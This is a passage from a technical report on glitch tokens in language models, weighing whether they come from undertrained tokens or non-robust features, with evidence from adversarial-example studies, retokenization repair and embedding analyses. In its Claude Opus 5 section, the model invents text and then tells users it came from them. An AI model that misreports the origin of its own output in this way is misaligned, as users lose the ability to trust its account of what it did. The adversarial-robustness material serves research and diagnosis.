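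They nevertheless think that bugs and features probably lie on a continuous spectrum, and their results support this. At 1/255, the share of bugs in the ordinary classifier is 23.1% with a score cutoff of 0.01, 51.4% with 0.05 and 64.3% with 0.10, and no gap in the scores separates bugs from features. Even an attack designed to produce bugs may slightly change some predictive patterns. The score also assumes that copies of a model trained from different starting points make similar decisions, and Crawford and colleagues expect this to fail for some architectures and datasets.

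### Other ways of training

A pattern can help a model predict labels and still be of little use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023; not the GlitchHunter developers) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used four methods to train models on CIFAR-10 pictures that kept only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier. One method was supervised learning, which uses labels. The other three do not use labels. Contrastive learning matches different versions of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in missing patches, and a diffusion model removes added noise.

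After each kind of training, Li and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the model's internal representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with normal pictures. A ratio of 1 would mean that the non-robust features were as good as the whole picture. The lowest ratio of the four methods, which they used as their result, was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. Random guessing among ten classes would already give a ratio of at least 0.1, so 0.307 is low. For the original supervised experiments, they report ratios of 0.823 and 0.854, which make the two kinds of feature look almost equally good.

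Li and colleagues show that the usefulness of non-robust features depends on the training method. A faint texture may separate cats from dogs well, but it helps little with filling in missing patches, so a model trained on that task is unlikely to preserve it. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that an attacker plants in training pictures so that a model associates it with a class. This comparison goes too far, because a planted mark is absent from normal pictures, whereas the patterns in the relabelling experiment helped a model classify unaltered ones.

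Li and colleagues also questioned the reverse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built pictures that kept only the features of an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on those pictures had produced a partly robust classifier. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found little robustness with any of the four methods, so they argued that the data can't be the only source of the weakness.

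Crawford and colleagues studied why such classifiers fail. At 8/255, their classifier trained on the "robust" pictures got 2.0% right, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. If bugs caused the difference, most successful attacks should have had scores near zero, but only 9.6% were below 0.10. The classifier had apparently found non-robust features again in pictures that were supposed to lack them. On this evidence, the gap exists mainly because such features are hard to remove from a dataset.

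### Artefacts or knowledge?

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that some non-robust features may be artefacts, a third category besides real patterns and noise. Artefacts arise when an instrument interacts with the thing it measures. For example, a lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates where a bright light was, but nothing shaped like a flare was in the scene. An artefact can be an excellent predictor and still mislead anyone who takes it for part of the world.

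Prediction alone can't settle the matter, and Buckner connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", yet people expect the next one to be green. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution has given people a sense of which properties to project into the future. Non-robust features are outside that sense, but this doesn't make them unreal. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see differences in plumage that looks uniformly dull to people.

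Buckner proposes ways to tell the two apart. One is to look for the same feature with several independent methods, as sociologists do when no single survey method is fully reliable. Another is to change the feature and see whether anything else changes, since editing a lens flare doesn't move the light. The first test gives mixed results. Non-robust features recur across architectures, which suggests they aren't artefacts of one network design. But in Li and colleagues' experiments, they become much less useful when the training method changes, as you would expect if they were artefacts of supervised learning. Buckner warns that the test is hard to apply until researchers know which training choices produce which features.

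Some non-robust features may be more familiar to people than they look. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) distinguish accidental patterns in a dataset from small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. They trained a classifier on randomly relabelled adversarial pictures, so that it learned mainly non-robust features, and tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures rebuilt to contain only robust ones. It scored 21% to 23%, when it should have scored about 10% if robust and non-robust features were unrelated. When the training pictures were relabelled by a fixed rule instead, which guards against leakage, the range was 11% to 14%, so the overlap is real but probably modest.

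### Negation words in text

The clearest accidental patterns are in language data. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In some widely used datasets, words such as "nobody", "no" and "never" are much more common in contradictions than in other pairs, probably because the people who wrote the second sentences often created contradictions by negating the first. A model can therefore label many pairs correctly by looking for a negation word in the second sentence and ignoring the first.

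The first half of the image-based definition applies unchanged. Let *y* be +1 for a contradiction and −1 for any other pair. Suppose a negation word appears in 40 of 100 contradictions and in 10 of 100 other pairs. Rescaled to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the feature *f*(*x*) is 1.73 when the word is present and −0.58 when it is absent. The average of *y*·*f*(*x*) is 0.35, so the feature is useful.

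Robustness is harder to apply to text, which has no obvious equivalent of a faint change to every pixel. Deleting "not" removes only three letters, but it reverses the meaning, and a reader would notice. One could instead allow any rewording that keeps the meaning. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is sleeping" and the second is "Nobody is asleep", which contradicts it. The second could be reworded as "Everyone is awake", which is still a contradiction but has no negation word. Similarly, "He is asleep" follows from the first sentence, and it could be reworded as "He is not awake", which still follows but has a negation word. If an attacker could reword every pair in this way, the average would fall to −1.15 and the feature would be non-robust.

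Negation words also differ from faint textures because people can see them. A reader sees "nobody" but does not treat it as evidence of a contradiction without checking the other sentence. The example therefore fits the formal definition for one choice of allowed changes, but not the common description of non-robust features as imperceptible. Anyone applying the definition to text, including single tokens, first has to decide which changes a reader would ignore.

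## Which tests tell a missing training signal from a non-robust feature?

A model's failure to copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" isn't enough to identify the cause, because a missing training signal and a non-robust feature can both produce errors that no person would make. Adding training data, splitting the text into other tokens or retraining the model should have different results depending on the cause. Researchers have tried some of these tests on tokens and others only on images.

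### Is the token's presence a useful feature?

A non-robust feature must predict the label in the data. The simplest feature a token can supply is its own presence, and Ilyas and colleagues' definition of usefulness limits how useful that feature can be. The derivation of this limit is original to this report.

Let *b*(*x*) be 1 if the token occurs in the input *x* and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the fraction of inputs that contain it. The average of *b* is *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the rescaled feature is

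$$f(x) = \frac{b(x) - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The label *y* is +1 or −1. For a language model, it could be +1 when the next word is "Paris" and −1 otherwise. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the average label of the inputs that contain the token and *q*<sub>0</sub> the average label of the others. The usefulness is then

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] = \frac{p(1-p)\,q_1 - (1-p)\,p\,q_0}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(q_1 - q_0)$$

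Both averages lie between −1 and +1, so they differ by at most 2, and the usefulness is at most 2√*p*.

We can check the formula against the earlier example, where negation words appear in a quarter of the sentence pairs, with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.6 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = −0.2. The formula gives 0.433 × 0.8 = 0.35, the same value as before. The table shows how quickly the limit falls for rarer tokens.

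| Inputs that contain the token | Highest possible usefulness |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 in a million | 0.002 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00006 |
| none | no feature exists |

In the last row, *b* is always zero, so it can't be rescaled to a variance of 1 and can't predict anything. Ilyas and colleagues also require a non-robust feature's usefulness to be "bounded away from zero", meaning above some fixed positive level. They don't set that level, but 0.00006 would fall below any practical choice.

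*p* is measured per input, not per token. If each input is 1,000 tokens long, a token that makes up one billionth of the text appears in about one input in a million.

A rare word can be very informative when it occurs. Few texts mention Ouagadougou, but those that do are probably about Burkina Faso. The formula for usefulness hides this because it averages over all inputs. A token that determines the answer every time it appears still has almost no usefulness if it appears in one input in a billion.

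A low limit also doesn't mean that the model has learned nothing about the token. In ten trillion tokens of training text, a token with a share of one in a billion occurs 10,000 times, so its input embedding has 10,000 chances to be corrected. Whether a token is undertrained depends on how many times it occurs, not on its share of the text. The usefulness test is therefore decisive only for tokens that never occurred or occurred a handful of times. The objection doesn't apply to those tokens, because the data contain nothing from which a model could learn what they indicate.

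The limit also applies only to the token's own presence. An untrained vector might resemble the vectors of other tokens by chance and trigger patterns the model learned from them.

### Does the error follow the training data?

Both explanations link errors to the training data, but they imply different effects from adding more. Adding text that contains the token should remove an error caused by a missing training signal, whereas adding examples in which a non-robust feature predicts the label should make the model rely on that feature more. For example, a model that has learned to associate "nobody" with contradictions won't stop doing so if it is trained on more contradictions that contain "nobody".

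The best available evidence comes from models that share a tokenizer but were trained on different text. Land and Bartolo confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" as undertrained in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The string is the same in all three models, so it can't explain the difference by itself. The gap between GPT-NeoX 20B and OLMo v1.7 and the link between suspicious embeddings and low token counts in OLMo support the same conclusion.

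A fragment hardly ever occurs on its own in any text, so it should be undertrained in every model that uses the vocabulary, whereas a string from one website should be undertrained only in models whose data lack that site. Land and Bartolo's examples fit this prediction. The fragment "FFIRMED" is undertrained in GPT-NeoX 20B, Pythia and OLMo, although OLMo was trained on different text from the other two. "medscimonit" appears only among the examples for OLMo. But Land and Bartolo chose their examples by hand, partly for similarity across models, so the examples don't show how often the pattern holds.

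The models in these comparisons also differ in more than their training data. Llama 3 8B has 556 confirmed tokens and Llama 3 70B has 462, even though both use the same tokenizer and were tested on the same number of tokens. Lists based on behaviour vary even more, as Li et al. found when they compared Llama 2 chat models of two sizes. The test therefore works best on tokens chosen for signs of undertraining, rather than on every token a model fails to repeat.

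A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, once with the r/counting pages and once without. A search of preprints found no such experiment on glitch tokens.

### Does splitting the token repair the error?

If a token's embedding causes the error, the model should do better when it receives the same text as several well-trained tokens. A non-robust feature of the text should survive this change. For example, if the tokenizer splits "nobody" into "no" and "body", the word is still in the text and is still associated with contradictions.

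Tang and colleagues have tested retokenization on the largest scale. They first deleted the merge rules that create glitch tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, this repaired 36.8% and 40.7% of the glitch tokens but caused failures in 9.7% and 6.5% of the normal ones, and the total number of glitch tokens rose in both models. In Qwen, for example, BPE builds the normal token "Infrastructure" from the glitch token "rastructure". Without the rule for "rastructure", the model receives "Infrastructure" in three pieces and fails on it.

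Their tool, GlitchPatch, avoids this by leaving the tokenizer alone. It replaces the number of a glitch token with the numbers of several other tokens just before the text enters the model. The replacement spells exactly the same string. To choose one, GlitchPatch works as follows:

1. Sort the vocabulary into glitch tokens and normal tokens with the repetition, spelling and character-counting tasks.
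2. For each glitch token, find the ways to write the same string with normal tokens, adding at most eight tokens.
3. Rank these splits by how often their pieces, and pairs of neighbouring pieces, fail a few extra prompts. Keep the best eight.
4. Discard any split that fails one of three check prompts, and score the rest on twelve more.
5. Test the best split on four new prompts, and store it only if it passes them all.

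The score in the fourth step is

$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

Here *m*<sub>+</sub> is the number of prompts that the original token passes. *N*<sub>fix</sub> counts the prompts that only the split passes, *N*<sub>reg</sub> counts those that only the original passes, and Δ is the number of tokens added. GlitchPatch accepts a split only if its score *U* is above 0.05. If the original token passes four prompts, and a split into three pieces passes those four and six more, the split scores 0.50 − 0.005 = 0.495. If the split failed one of the original four, its score would drop by 0.50 and GlitchPatch would reject it.

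Across ten models, GlitchPatch repaired an average of 85.1% of glitch tokens (range 80.5% to 91.0%). A token counted as repaired only if it passed all three tasks on prompts that the search had not used. Glitch tokens fell from an average of 14.9% of the vocabulary to 2.3%. Among tokens that had failed repetition, which are more likely to be undertrained, the average repair rate was 82.2%.

These rates overstate how well splitting works in general, because GlitchPatch tries up to eight splits and keeps one only if it passes the tests. A fixed rule gives a fairer figure, and Tang and colleagues tested several on three models, again replacing only the glitch tokens.

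| Way of splitting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo the last merge | 38.4% | 41.9% | 43.5% |
| Undo two levels of merges | 35.1% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| Undo three levels of merges | 39.2% | 39.7% | 41.8% |
| Split into single characters or bytes | 47.6% | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.0% | 87.5% | 89.0% |

Undoing the last merge repairs 38% to 44% of the glitch tokens. This may understate how well splitting works, because the rule can leave another glitch token in place. In GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, splitting "Fan" off " TheNitromeFan" would leave " TheNitrome", which is also a suspected glitch token. When GlitchPatch considered only one candidate split per token in Qwen3.8-27B, with all pieces normal, it still repaired 71.8%. But it ranks candidates using the results for neighbouring pairs of pieces, so when a split has only two pieces, the ranking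 already uses the result for the whole string.

Splitting a glitch token also helps the model predict the text that follows. For each of the ten models, Tang and colleagues chose 1,000 glitch tokens at random and had another model write passages containing them. They measured the loss on the 32 tokens after each glitch token, which are the same whether or not GlitchPatch splits it. Splitting lowered the loss by 3.8% on average. The pieces therefore give the model information about the context that the single token didn't, so the repair does more than help it copy or spell.

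None of this shows that most of the repaired tokens were undertrained, because Tang and colleagues' test flags far more tokens than Land and Bartolo's. Llama-3.1-8B has 22,026 glitch tokens, while its predecessor Llama 3 8B, which has the same vocabulary size, has 556 confirmed undertrained tokens. If the newer model has a similar number of undertrained tokens, they make up about 2.5% of its glitch tokens. The repair rate would then be almost the same whether splitting worked on all of them or none.

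A feature tied to one particular token could also disappear when the text is split into different tokens. Suppose a token occurs often in training, but almost always in spam, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of spam. Splitting the token could remove the error even though the model had plenty of examples. If splitting the token fixes the error, that shows the fault is in the token, but not that the token was rare in training.

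The test can't be applied to 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, which are short units or single bytes with no alternative spelling in normal tokens. The most useful next step would be to apply the one-step split separately to confirmed undertrained tokens and to common tokens that glitch. Tang and colleagues don't report this comparison.

### Can a model learn from the errors?

The relabelling experiment on images showed that a new model can learn something useful from the alterations that fooled an old one. A version for tokens could use news articles in ten topics:

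1. Train a classifier on correctly labelled articles.
2. Give each topic a different, wrong target topic by a fixed rule.
3. Add glitch tokens to each article until the classifier puts it in the target topic.
4. Label the altered articles with their target topics and train a new model on them.
5. Test the new model on normal articles with their correct labels.

A model that learned from the ordinary words would score close to zero, because the rule pairs those words with the wrong topics. If the glitch tokens carried a non-robust feature of real articles, the new model should score above the 10% expected from guessing. If they only lacked a training signal, it should not, because what it learned about them would not help with articles that don't contain them. The third step might even fail, because an untrained vector may disrupt the classifier without pushing it towards any chosen topic.

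A score at or below chance would be evidence against a predictive feature, but it would not prove undertraining. Crawford and colleagues found that relabelling also fails for adversarial bugs in images. None of the studies discussed here includes this experiment on glitch tokens.

The closest work on language is by Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They searched for strings that people can't read but that models can turn back into an ordinary sentence. Each search began with the sentence's words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks. It then replaced one token at a time, keeping the version from which two models were most likely to reconstruct the original. One result, for a sentence about starfish, contains "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly".

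The strings also worked on models that were not used in the search. When GPT-4o read invented facts in this form, it answered 88% of questions about them correctly, compared with 98% for normal text and 61% for the shuffled strings the search started from.

Duan and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs of instructions and answers, replaced only the instructions with unreadable versions, and trained three models on the resulting pairs. The table shows the models' scores on MixEval, a collection of questions from many tests, where 1 is a perfect score.

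| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unreadable versions | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| None | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |

The unreadable instructions worked almost as well as the normal ones, and clearly better than random tokens. But this is weaker evidence for non-robust features than the image experiment. The answers were correct for the instructions, so the training data contained no wrong labels. The strings were also more like badly scrambled sentences than faint textures in a photograph, because they kept many of the original words and the models relied mainly on those. When Duan and colleagues removed the original words from the search, performance was much worse.

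The study shows that a string can look like nonsense and still carry information that several models use, so a glitch token's odd appearance is not evidence that it lacks a training signal.

### Do the same errors return with a new random seed?

A random seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting weights. Training the same model on the same data with several seeds could distinguish three explanations if we check both which tokens fail and what the model writes instead. The predictions of these explanations are inferred from the explanations themselves, and no published study has tested them together.

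| Cause of the error | Do the same inputs fail? | Does the same wrong answer return? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing training signal | yes | often not |
| Non-robust feature | yes | yes |
| Adversarial bug | rarely | rarely |

One test is to train copies of the model on the same data with different random seeds. The data determine which tokens lack a training signal, so the same tokens should fail in every copy. But the mistakes might differ, because an unseen token's input embedding starts as random numbers that depend on the seed. One copy might treat " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and another might treat it as something else. With a non-robust feature, the copies learn the same pattern from the data, so they should make the same mistake.

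The prediction about wrong answers is weaker when weight decay shrinks the embeddings of unseen tokens almost to zero, because every copy of the model then relies on the surrounding text and may give the same wrong answer.

The score that Crawford and colleagues use for images would have to be adapted for tokens. An undertrained token could shift the copies' average output a long way because every copy fails to process it, and the token would then score like a predictive feature. A version for tokens would also have to check whether the copies agree on the wrong answer.

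The search of preprints found no experiment with new seeds on glitch tokens. The closest evidence comes from Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They compared five seeds of small Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, on 4,662 tokens of text. For each position, they measured how much two copies' predictions differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

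$$D = \sum_s p(s)\,\log\frac{p(s)}{p'(s)}$$

Here *p*(*s*) and *p*′(*s*) are the probabilities that the two copies assign to the next token *s*. The result is zero if the two copies assign identical probabilities. If one assigns 90% and 10% to two tokens and the other assigns 50% to each, the result is 0.37.

By the end of training, the copies made fairly similar predictions when the next token in the text was common. When it was rare, their predictions differed more than before training, when every copy gave all tokens similar probabilities. This fits the idea that chance has more influence where there are few training examples. But Fehlauer and colleagues grouped the results by the token being predicted, while a glitch token causes trouble when it appears in the model's input. Their tokens also come from ordinary text, where undertrained tokens rarely occur.

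Some indirect evidence suggests that the same tokens fail in separately trained models. Land and Bartolo report very similar results for GPT-NeoX 20B and Pythia 6.7B, both trained on the Pile. The examples for both models include "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", the last two presumably fragments of "taxpayer" and "affidavit". The models differ in size as well as in their starting weights, and the comparison doesn't cover the wrong answers they give.

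*PolyPythias* (2025) provides the models for a proper test, extending the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The main drawback is that Pythia's tokenizer matches its training data unusually well. There may therefore be few undertrained tokens to study, and fragments would be the best candidates.

The table below compares the predictions of the two explanations and the evidence from tokens so far.

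| Test | Missing training signal | Non-robust feature | Evidence from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of the token's presence | close to zero, or undefined if the token never occurred | clearly above zero | the limit of 2√*p* is decisive only for tokens with almost no occurrences |
| More training examples | the error disappears | the model relies on the feature more | models with a shared tokenizer support a missing signal, but no controlled experiment found |
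| Splitting the token | well-trained pieces repair the error | a feature of the text survives, but a feature of one token may not | a fixed one-step split repairs 38% to 44% on three models, mostly tokens that are probably not severely undertrained |
| Relabelling | the new model learns nothing useful for normal text | the new model beats chance on normal text | not tested on glitch tokens in the studies discussed here |
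| New random seeds | the same tokens fail, often with different wrong answers | the same inputs fail with the same wrong answers | no direct test found, though two related models share some undertrained tokens |

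## Which failures fit neither explanation cleanly?

Many real failures are harder to classify than a token that never occurred in training, which lacks a training signal, or a faint texture that separates cats from dogs, which is a non-robust feature. Some involve tokens that occurred only a few times, or very often but always in the same setting. At least one case that researchers have cited as a glitch token may involve no faulty token at all.

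### Chinese spam in gpt-oss

In 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which comes in 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter versions. It uses the same o200k vocabulary as GPT-4o and GPT-5, so its embeddings are rare evidence of how OpenAI's models treat the Chinese advertising strings in that vocabulary.

An analysis from September 2025 measured the length of every embedding in gpt-oss. About 936 tokens form a separate group with lengths of around 2. They include reserved tokens and eleven byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8, as expected for unused entries. The group also includes an odd five-byte token. Its first two bytes encode 境 in GBK, an older Chinese encoding, and the other three encode 门 in UTF-8. Together the characters mean "border gate", so the token probably comes from text that mixed two encodings within one word.

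If OpenAI had filtered all the spam out of the training text, the advertising tokens should be in this group too. But many of them have some of the longest embeddings in the vocabulary.

| Token | Rough meaning | Length of embedding |
|---|---|---|
| " accordingly" | (English word) | 246.7 |
| "The" | (English word) | 233.2 |
| "这里只有精品" | "only fine things here" | 212.4 |
| "天天好彩票" | "good lottery every day" | 206.6 |
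| Unused tokens | none | about 2 |

A search for short embeddings, such as the one Land and Bartolo use for untied models, would rank these advertising tokens among the least suspicious. Yet OpenAI's models often fail on them. The analysis tested five models on 50 of the Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. Each model had four tries per token to translate it into English and name its language. Claude 4, included as a control, was always right, so the tokens are not too obscure to translate. The table counts the 49 results that the analysis lists.

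| Model | Right every time | Right one to three times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 10 | 13 | 26 |

An untrained embedding contains no information about the characters it stands for, so a correct translation is good evidence that the token occurred in training. A wrong translation is weaker evidence that it never did. The analysis concludes that the unrecognised tokens were probably absent from gpt-oss's training data, but their long embeddings are evidence against this, because an absent token should have ended up with the other 936. It seems more likely that these tokens occurred a few times, in contexts that gave little indication of their meaning.

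Some of GPT-5's answers also suggest partial learning. When asked about a phrase for watching explicit videos, it correctly said the text was Chinese and had to do with watching something, and listed some of the characters. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The reply is in the wrong language but close in meaning, unlike ChatGPT's "distribute" for " SolidGoldMagikarp".

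The models were more likely to recognise tokens with more search hits on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The rank correlation between hits and correct answers was 0.448, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures rank the tokens in the same order. GitHub hosts spam pages and lists of phrases for moderators to block, so the tokens may have entered the training data from there. But a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too, so the correlation can't identify the source. If blocklists were the source, each phrase would have appeared in the training data beside other banned phrases and rarely in a sentence that explained it.

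Readers of the analysis questioned its use of embedding length. One pointed out that many factors affect length and that only controlled experiments could separate them. The reader also noted that attributing the short embeddings to weight decay assumes that decay acts directly on the embeddings and that the input and output embeddings are untied. These objections barely weaken the case for the short group, because it contains bytes that can't appear in valid text, whatever made their embeddings short. They matter more for the advertising tokens, because nobody has established why their embeddings are so long.

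Adam's larger steps for rare tokens may be part of the reason. If a token occurred only a few times, in very similar spam, its embedding could have moved far in one direction. In the analysis, the long embeddings were also more similar in direction than average, which fits this idea. Testing this idea would require the training data or a new training run.

### Tokens from one kind of page

The catalogue of GPT-2's glitch tokens in OpenWebText includes several that occur almost entirely on one kind of page. The symbol "ⓘ" appears in 27 of the 20,610 files, mostly in long lists of places where minerals occur. When asked what the symbol means, GPT-2 either describes it vaguely as a geological term or starts listing geological surveys.

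GPT-4o-mini makes a similar mistake with "風吹けば名無し", literally "nameless if the wind blows". This was the default username on baseball-themed boards of the Japanese forum 2channel, and the model invents a meaning related to baseball. In both cases the model has learned where the token is found but gives the wrong meaning.

Whether this counts as a predictive feature depends on which texts are included. The table applies the formula for the usefulness of a token's presence to two collections of text. The label is +1 for geology and −1 for anything else, and the example assumes that "ⓘ" appears on geology pages and nowhere else.

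| Collection | Share of pages with "ⓘ" | Average label with it | Average label without it | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half mineral lists with the symbol, half other subjects | 1 in 2 | +1 | −1 | 1.0 |
| General web text with very little geology | 1 in a million | +1 | about −1 | 0.002 |

The symbol indicates geology equally well in both collections, but it is a perfect predictor in the first and almost useless in the second. GPT-2 learned the association even though it was trained on general text.

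In the first collection, the symbol could also be a non-robust feature. A reader would hardly notice if someone deleted it from a list of minerals, but a classifier that relied on it might change its answer.

The 13 examples of " practition" in OpenWebText show how narrow the evidence for a token can be. One is "practitionerr", which GPT-2's tokenizer splits into " practition" and "err", although " practitioner" is a token. The tokenizer merges "err" first because it has a much lower token number (8,056 versus 32,110 for " practitioner").

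In all 13 examples, " practition" is followed by the rest of a longer word. A model that learned anything from them would learn that the token never ends a word, but a request to repeat " practition" requires the model to stop there. The token is undertrained by count, but its contexts also form a consistent pattern that leads to the wrong answer in this test. Even if OpenWebText held only a million pages, the usefulness of the token's presence would be at most 0.007, and 13 examples may be too few for GPT-2 to have learned the pattern. A shortage of examples is therefore the better explanation, but the data does not rule out a non-robust feature.

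The catalogue's author proposes instead that GPT-2 learns to ignore a token that gives no information about the text after it, however often the token occurs, and that the model fails when a prompt such as "What is the meaning of ...?" draws attention to that token. As evidence, the author inserted a long run of "ÃÂ" into the prompt "Paris is the capital of". GPT-2 completed it once with "France" and once with "the world's largest and most populous Arab country". Without the inserted string, it wrote "France" once and "the European Union" once. Two completions of each version are too few to show that GPT-2 ignores the string.

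The token ".[" is better evidence that rarity isn't the only cause. It occurs in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, yet the catalogue lists it as a glitch token. It occurs mostly in text from Wikipedia, where a full stop often comes just before a bracketed reference number. GPT-2's real training text may have contained less of Wikipedia, and so fewer instances of the token. The token may also fail because punctuation can merge with the quotation marks around it in a prompt. Either way, its place on the list doesn't show that it was undertrained.

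Model size also affects these failures. The catalogue reports that "ertodd", a piece of the name " petertodd", often takes over the reply in the smallest GPT-2 but rarely does so in the largest. A larger model may need fewer examples to learn when a strong association doesn't apply.

### Pieces of common words

Watkins tested how often GPT-3 and GPT-J could repeat each token in their vocabulary. He distinguished failures on "headless" tokens, such as "ertain", "acebook" and "ortunately", from failures on "true glitch tokens", such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " petertodd". The headless tokens seem unlikely to be undertrained, because "certain", "Facebook" and "fortunately" are common words.

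A common word doesn't necessarily train the tokens that match parts of it. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the tokenizer probably uses the normal token "Infrastructure" in many places where it would otherwise use the glitch token "rastructure". The shorter token could therefore be badly undertrained even if the training text mentions infrastructure millions of times, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often that token occurred.

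Other fragments do occur as tokens in ordinary text. The o200k tokenizer splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode". In gpt-oss, "ocode" has the third-longest embedding of any English token (235.1). Length alone is uncertain evidence, but "pseudocode" should be common when a model trains on programming problems, so "ocode" has probably had plenty of training.

"CHANTABILITY" is a more puzzling case. When asked to spell it, GPT-4o produces "Chanceability". The token is the end of "MERCHANTABILITY", which many software licences print in capitals when they disclaim warranties. It should be common in collections of code, but almost always after "MER" and in nearly the same sentence.

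To predict the rest of a licence, a model has to identify a token in it but doesn't need to know the token's letters. If the model can continue the licence perfectly but can't spell the token, training does little to correct it, because few, if any, of the many examples of the token teach its spelling. Calling such a token undertrained would be misleading if the term means that it rarely occurred.

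The headless tokens also resemble non-robust features in one respect. When ChatGPT turned "ysics" into "physics", it followed a pattern that is almost always right in ordinary text, where "ysics" comes after "ph". The pattern fails only because the prompt presents the ending alone. However, a person would notice the missing letters at once, so removing them isn't the small, easily ignored change that the definition of a non-robust feature requires.

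Counting each fragment's occurrences in the tokenized training text would separate the two kinds. A fragment like "rastructure" might have a count near zero, while "CHANTABILITY" should have a high one. A repetition or spelling test can't separate them, because tokens of both kinds can fail it.

### "See the below" in Claude Opus 5

In July 2026 users found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could behave strangely when given a short prompt of ordinary words, "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else. Claude sometimes replied, as expected, that nothing had arrived. At other times it wrote the missing text itself, including stories, mathematical proofs and messages that seemed to come from a user.

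Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a forum post about this prompt, as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but the post doesn't identify any abnormal vocabulary entry. Its author first suspected that Claude was revealing other users' prompts, then concluded that Claude was acting like a base model, one that hasn't been trained as an assistant and simply continues the text it receives.

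Several details support this explanation. Claude wrote a proof when asked for "the math proof below" and a story when asked for "the story below", so it used the ordinary words in the prompt correctly. When users asked why it had written the text, Claude said the text had come from them. The replies often read like a continuation of the user's message, and some started with a colon, as though mid-sentence.

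In *What Claude saw below*, the researcher Nicholls describes several hundred such replies. When the app's memory feature was on, the replies often drew on his work and family. One was a biography of his late father, and another was a rejection letter for a study he had never conducted. Nicholls thinks the replies are very unlikely to be leaked data, because they contained details of his life and many of Claude's favourite phrases. He thinks training on many user messages is enough to explain how Claude could write new ones.

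The best clue to the cause is which punctuation triggers the behaviour. A later version of *What Claude Saw Below* traces the first reports to 27 July, when users on X shared similar results. The next day, the blog post *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (Austin's Nerdy Things, 2026) described 649 trials with punctuation. According to Nicholls, three hyphens or two hash signs at the end of a prompt reliably triggered the behaviour in those trials, but two hyphens did not.

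In Markdown, a common way to format plain text, three hyphens draw a dividing line and two hash signs start a heading. Both signal that more text follows, while two hyphens do not. The three hyphens and the hash signs are also very common, so they are unlikely to be undertrained. The trigger seems to be the signal itself, which different tokens can provide, so a fault in a single embedding would not explain the failure.

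The behaviour was also unreliable. In the comments on *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one person triggered it about 70% of the time with one form of the prompt. Another failed more than 30 times in Claude's app but succeeded through the API. Users also saw it in the earlier Opus 4.8. By 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5 and suspected that Anthropic had changed something, though the company had made no public comment.

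Non-robust features explain this behaviour better than undertrained tokens do, but only partly. In ordinary documents, a dividing line or a heading correctly predicts that more text will follow. Most people would ignore the removal of one of three hyphens, yet it changed Claude's replies a lot. Two related models also behaved the same way, which suggests a shared pattern rather than a quirk of one model.

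A person reading "see the below —" would also expect more text, so Claude's use of the pattern is unsurprising. The mistake is that Claude supplies the text itself, when the user's turn has ended and an assistant should reply that something is missing. One commenter called this a problem of role perception, meaning how the model separates the user's words from its own. That seems the most natural reading, but confirming it would require access to Claude's internals or training data.

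Tang and colleagues' other recent examples vary in strength. The GPT-5 example involves single vocabulary entries, including the Chinese advertising tokens. The GPT-6 example is weaker because it is a user's bug report about an endless repetition loop, which need not come from a faulty token.

### Where the distinction stops being useful

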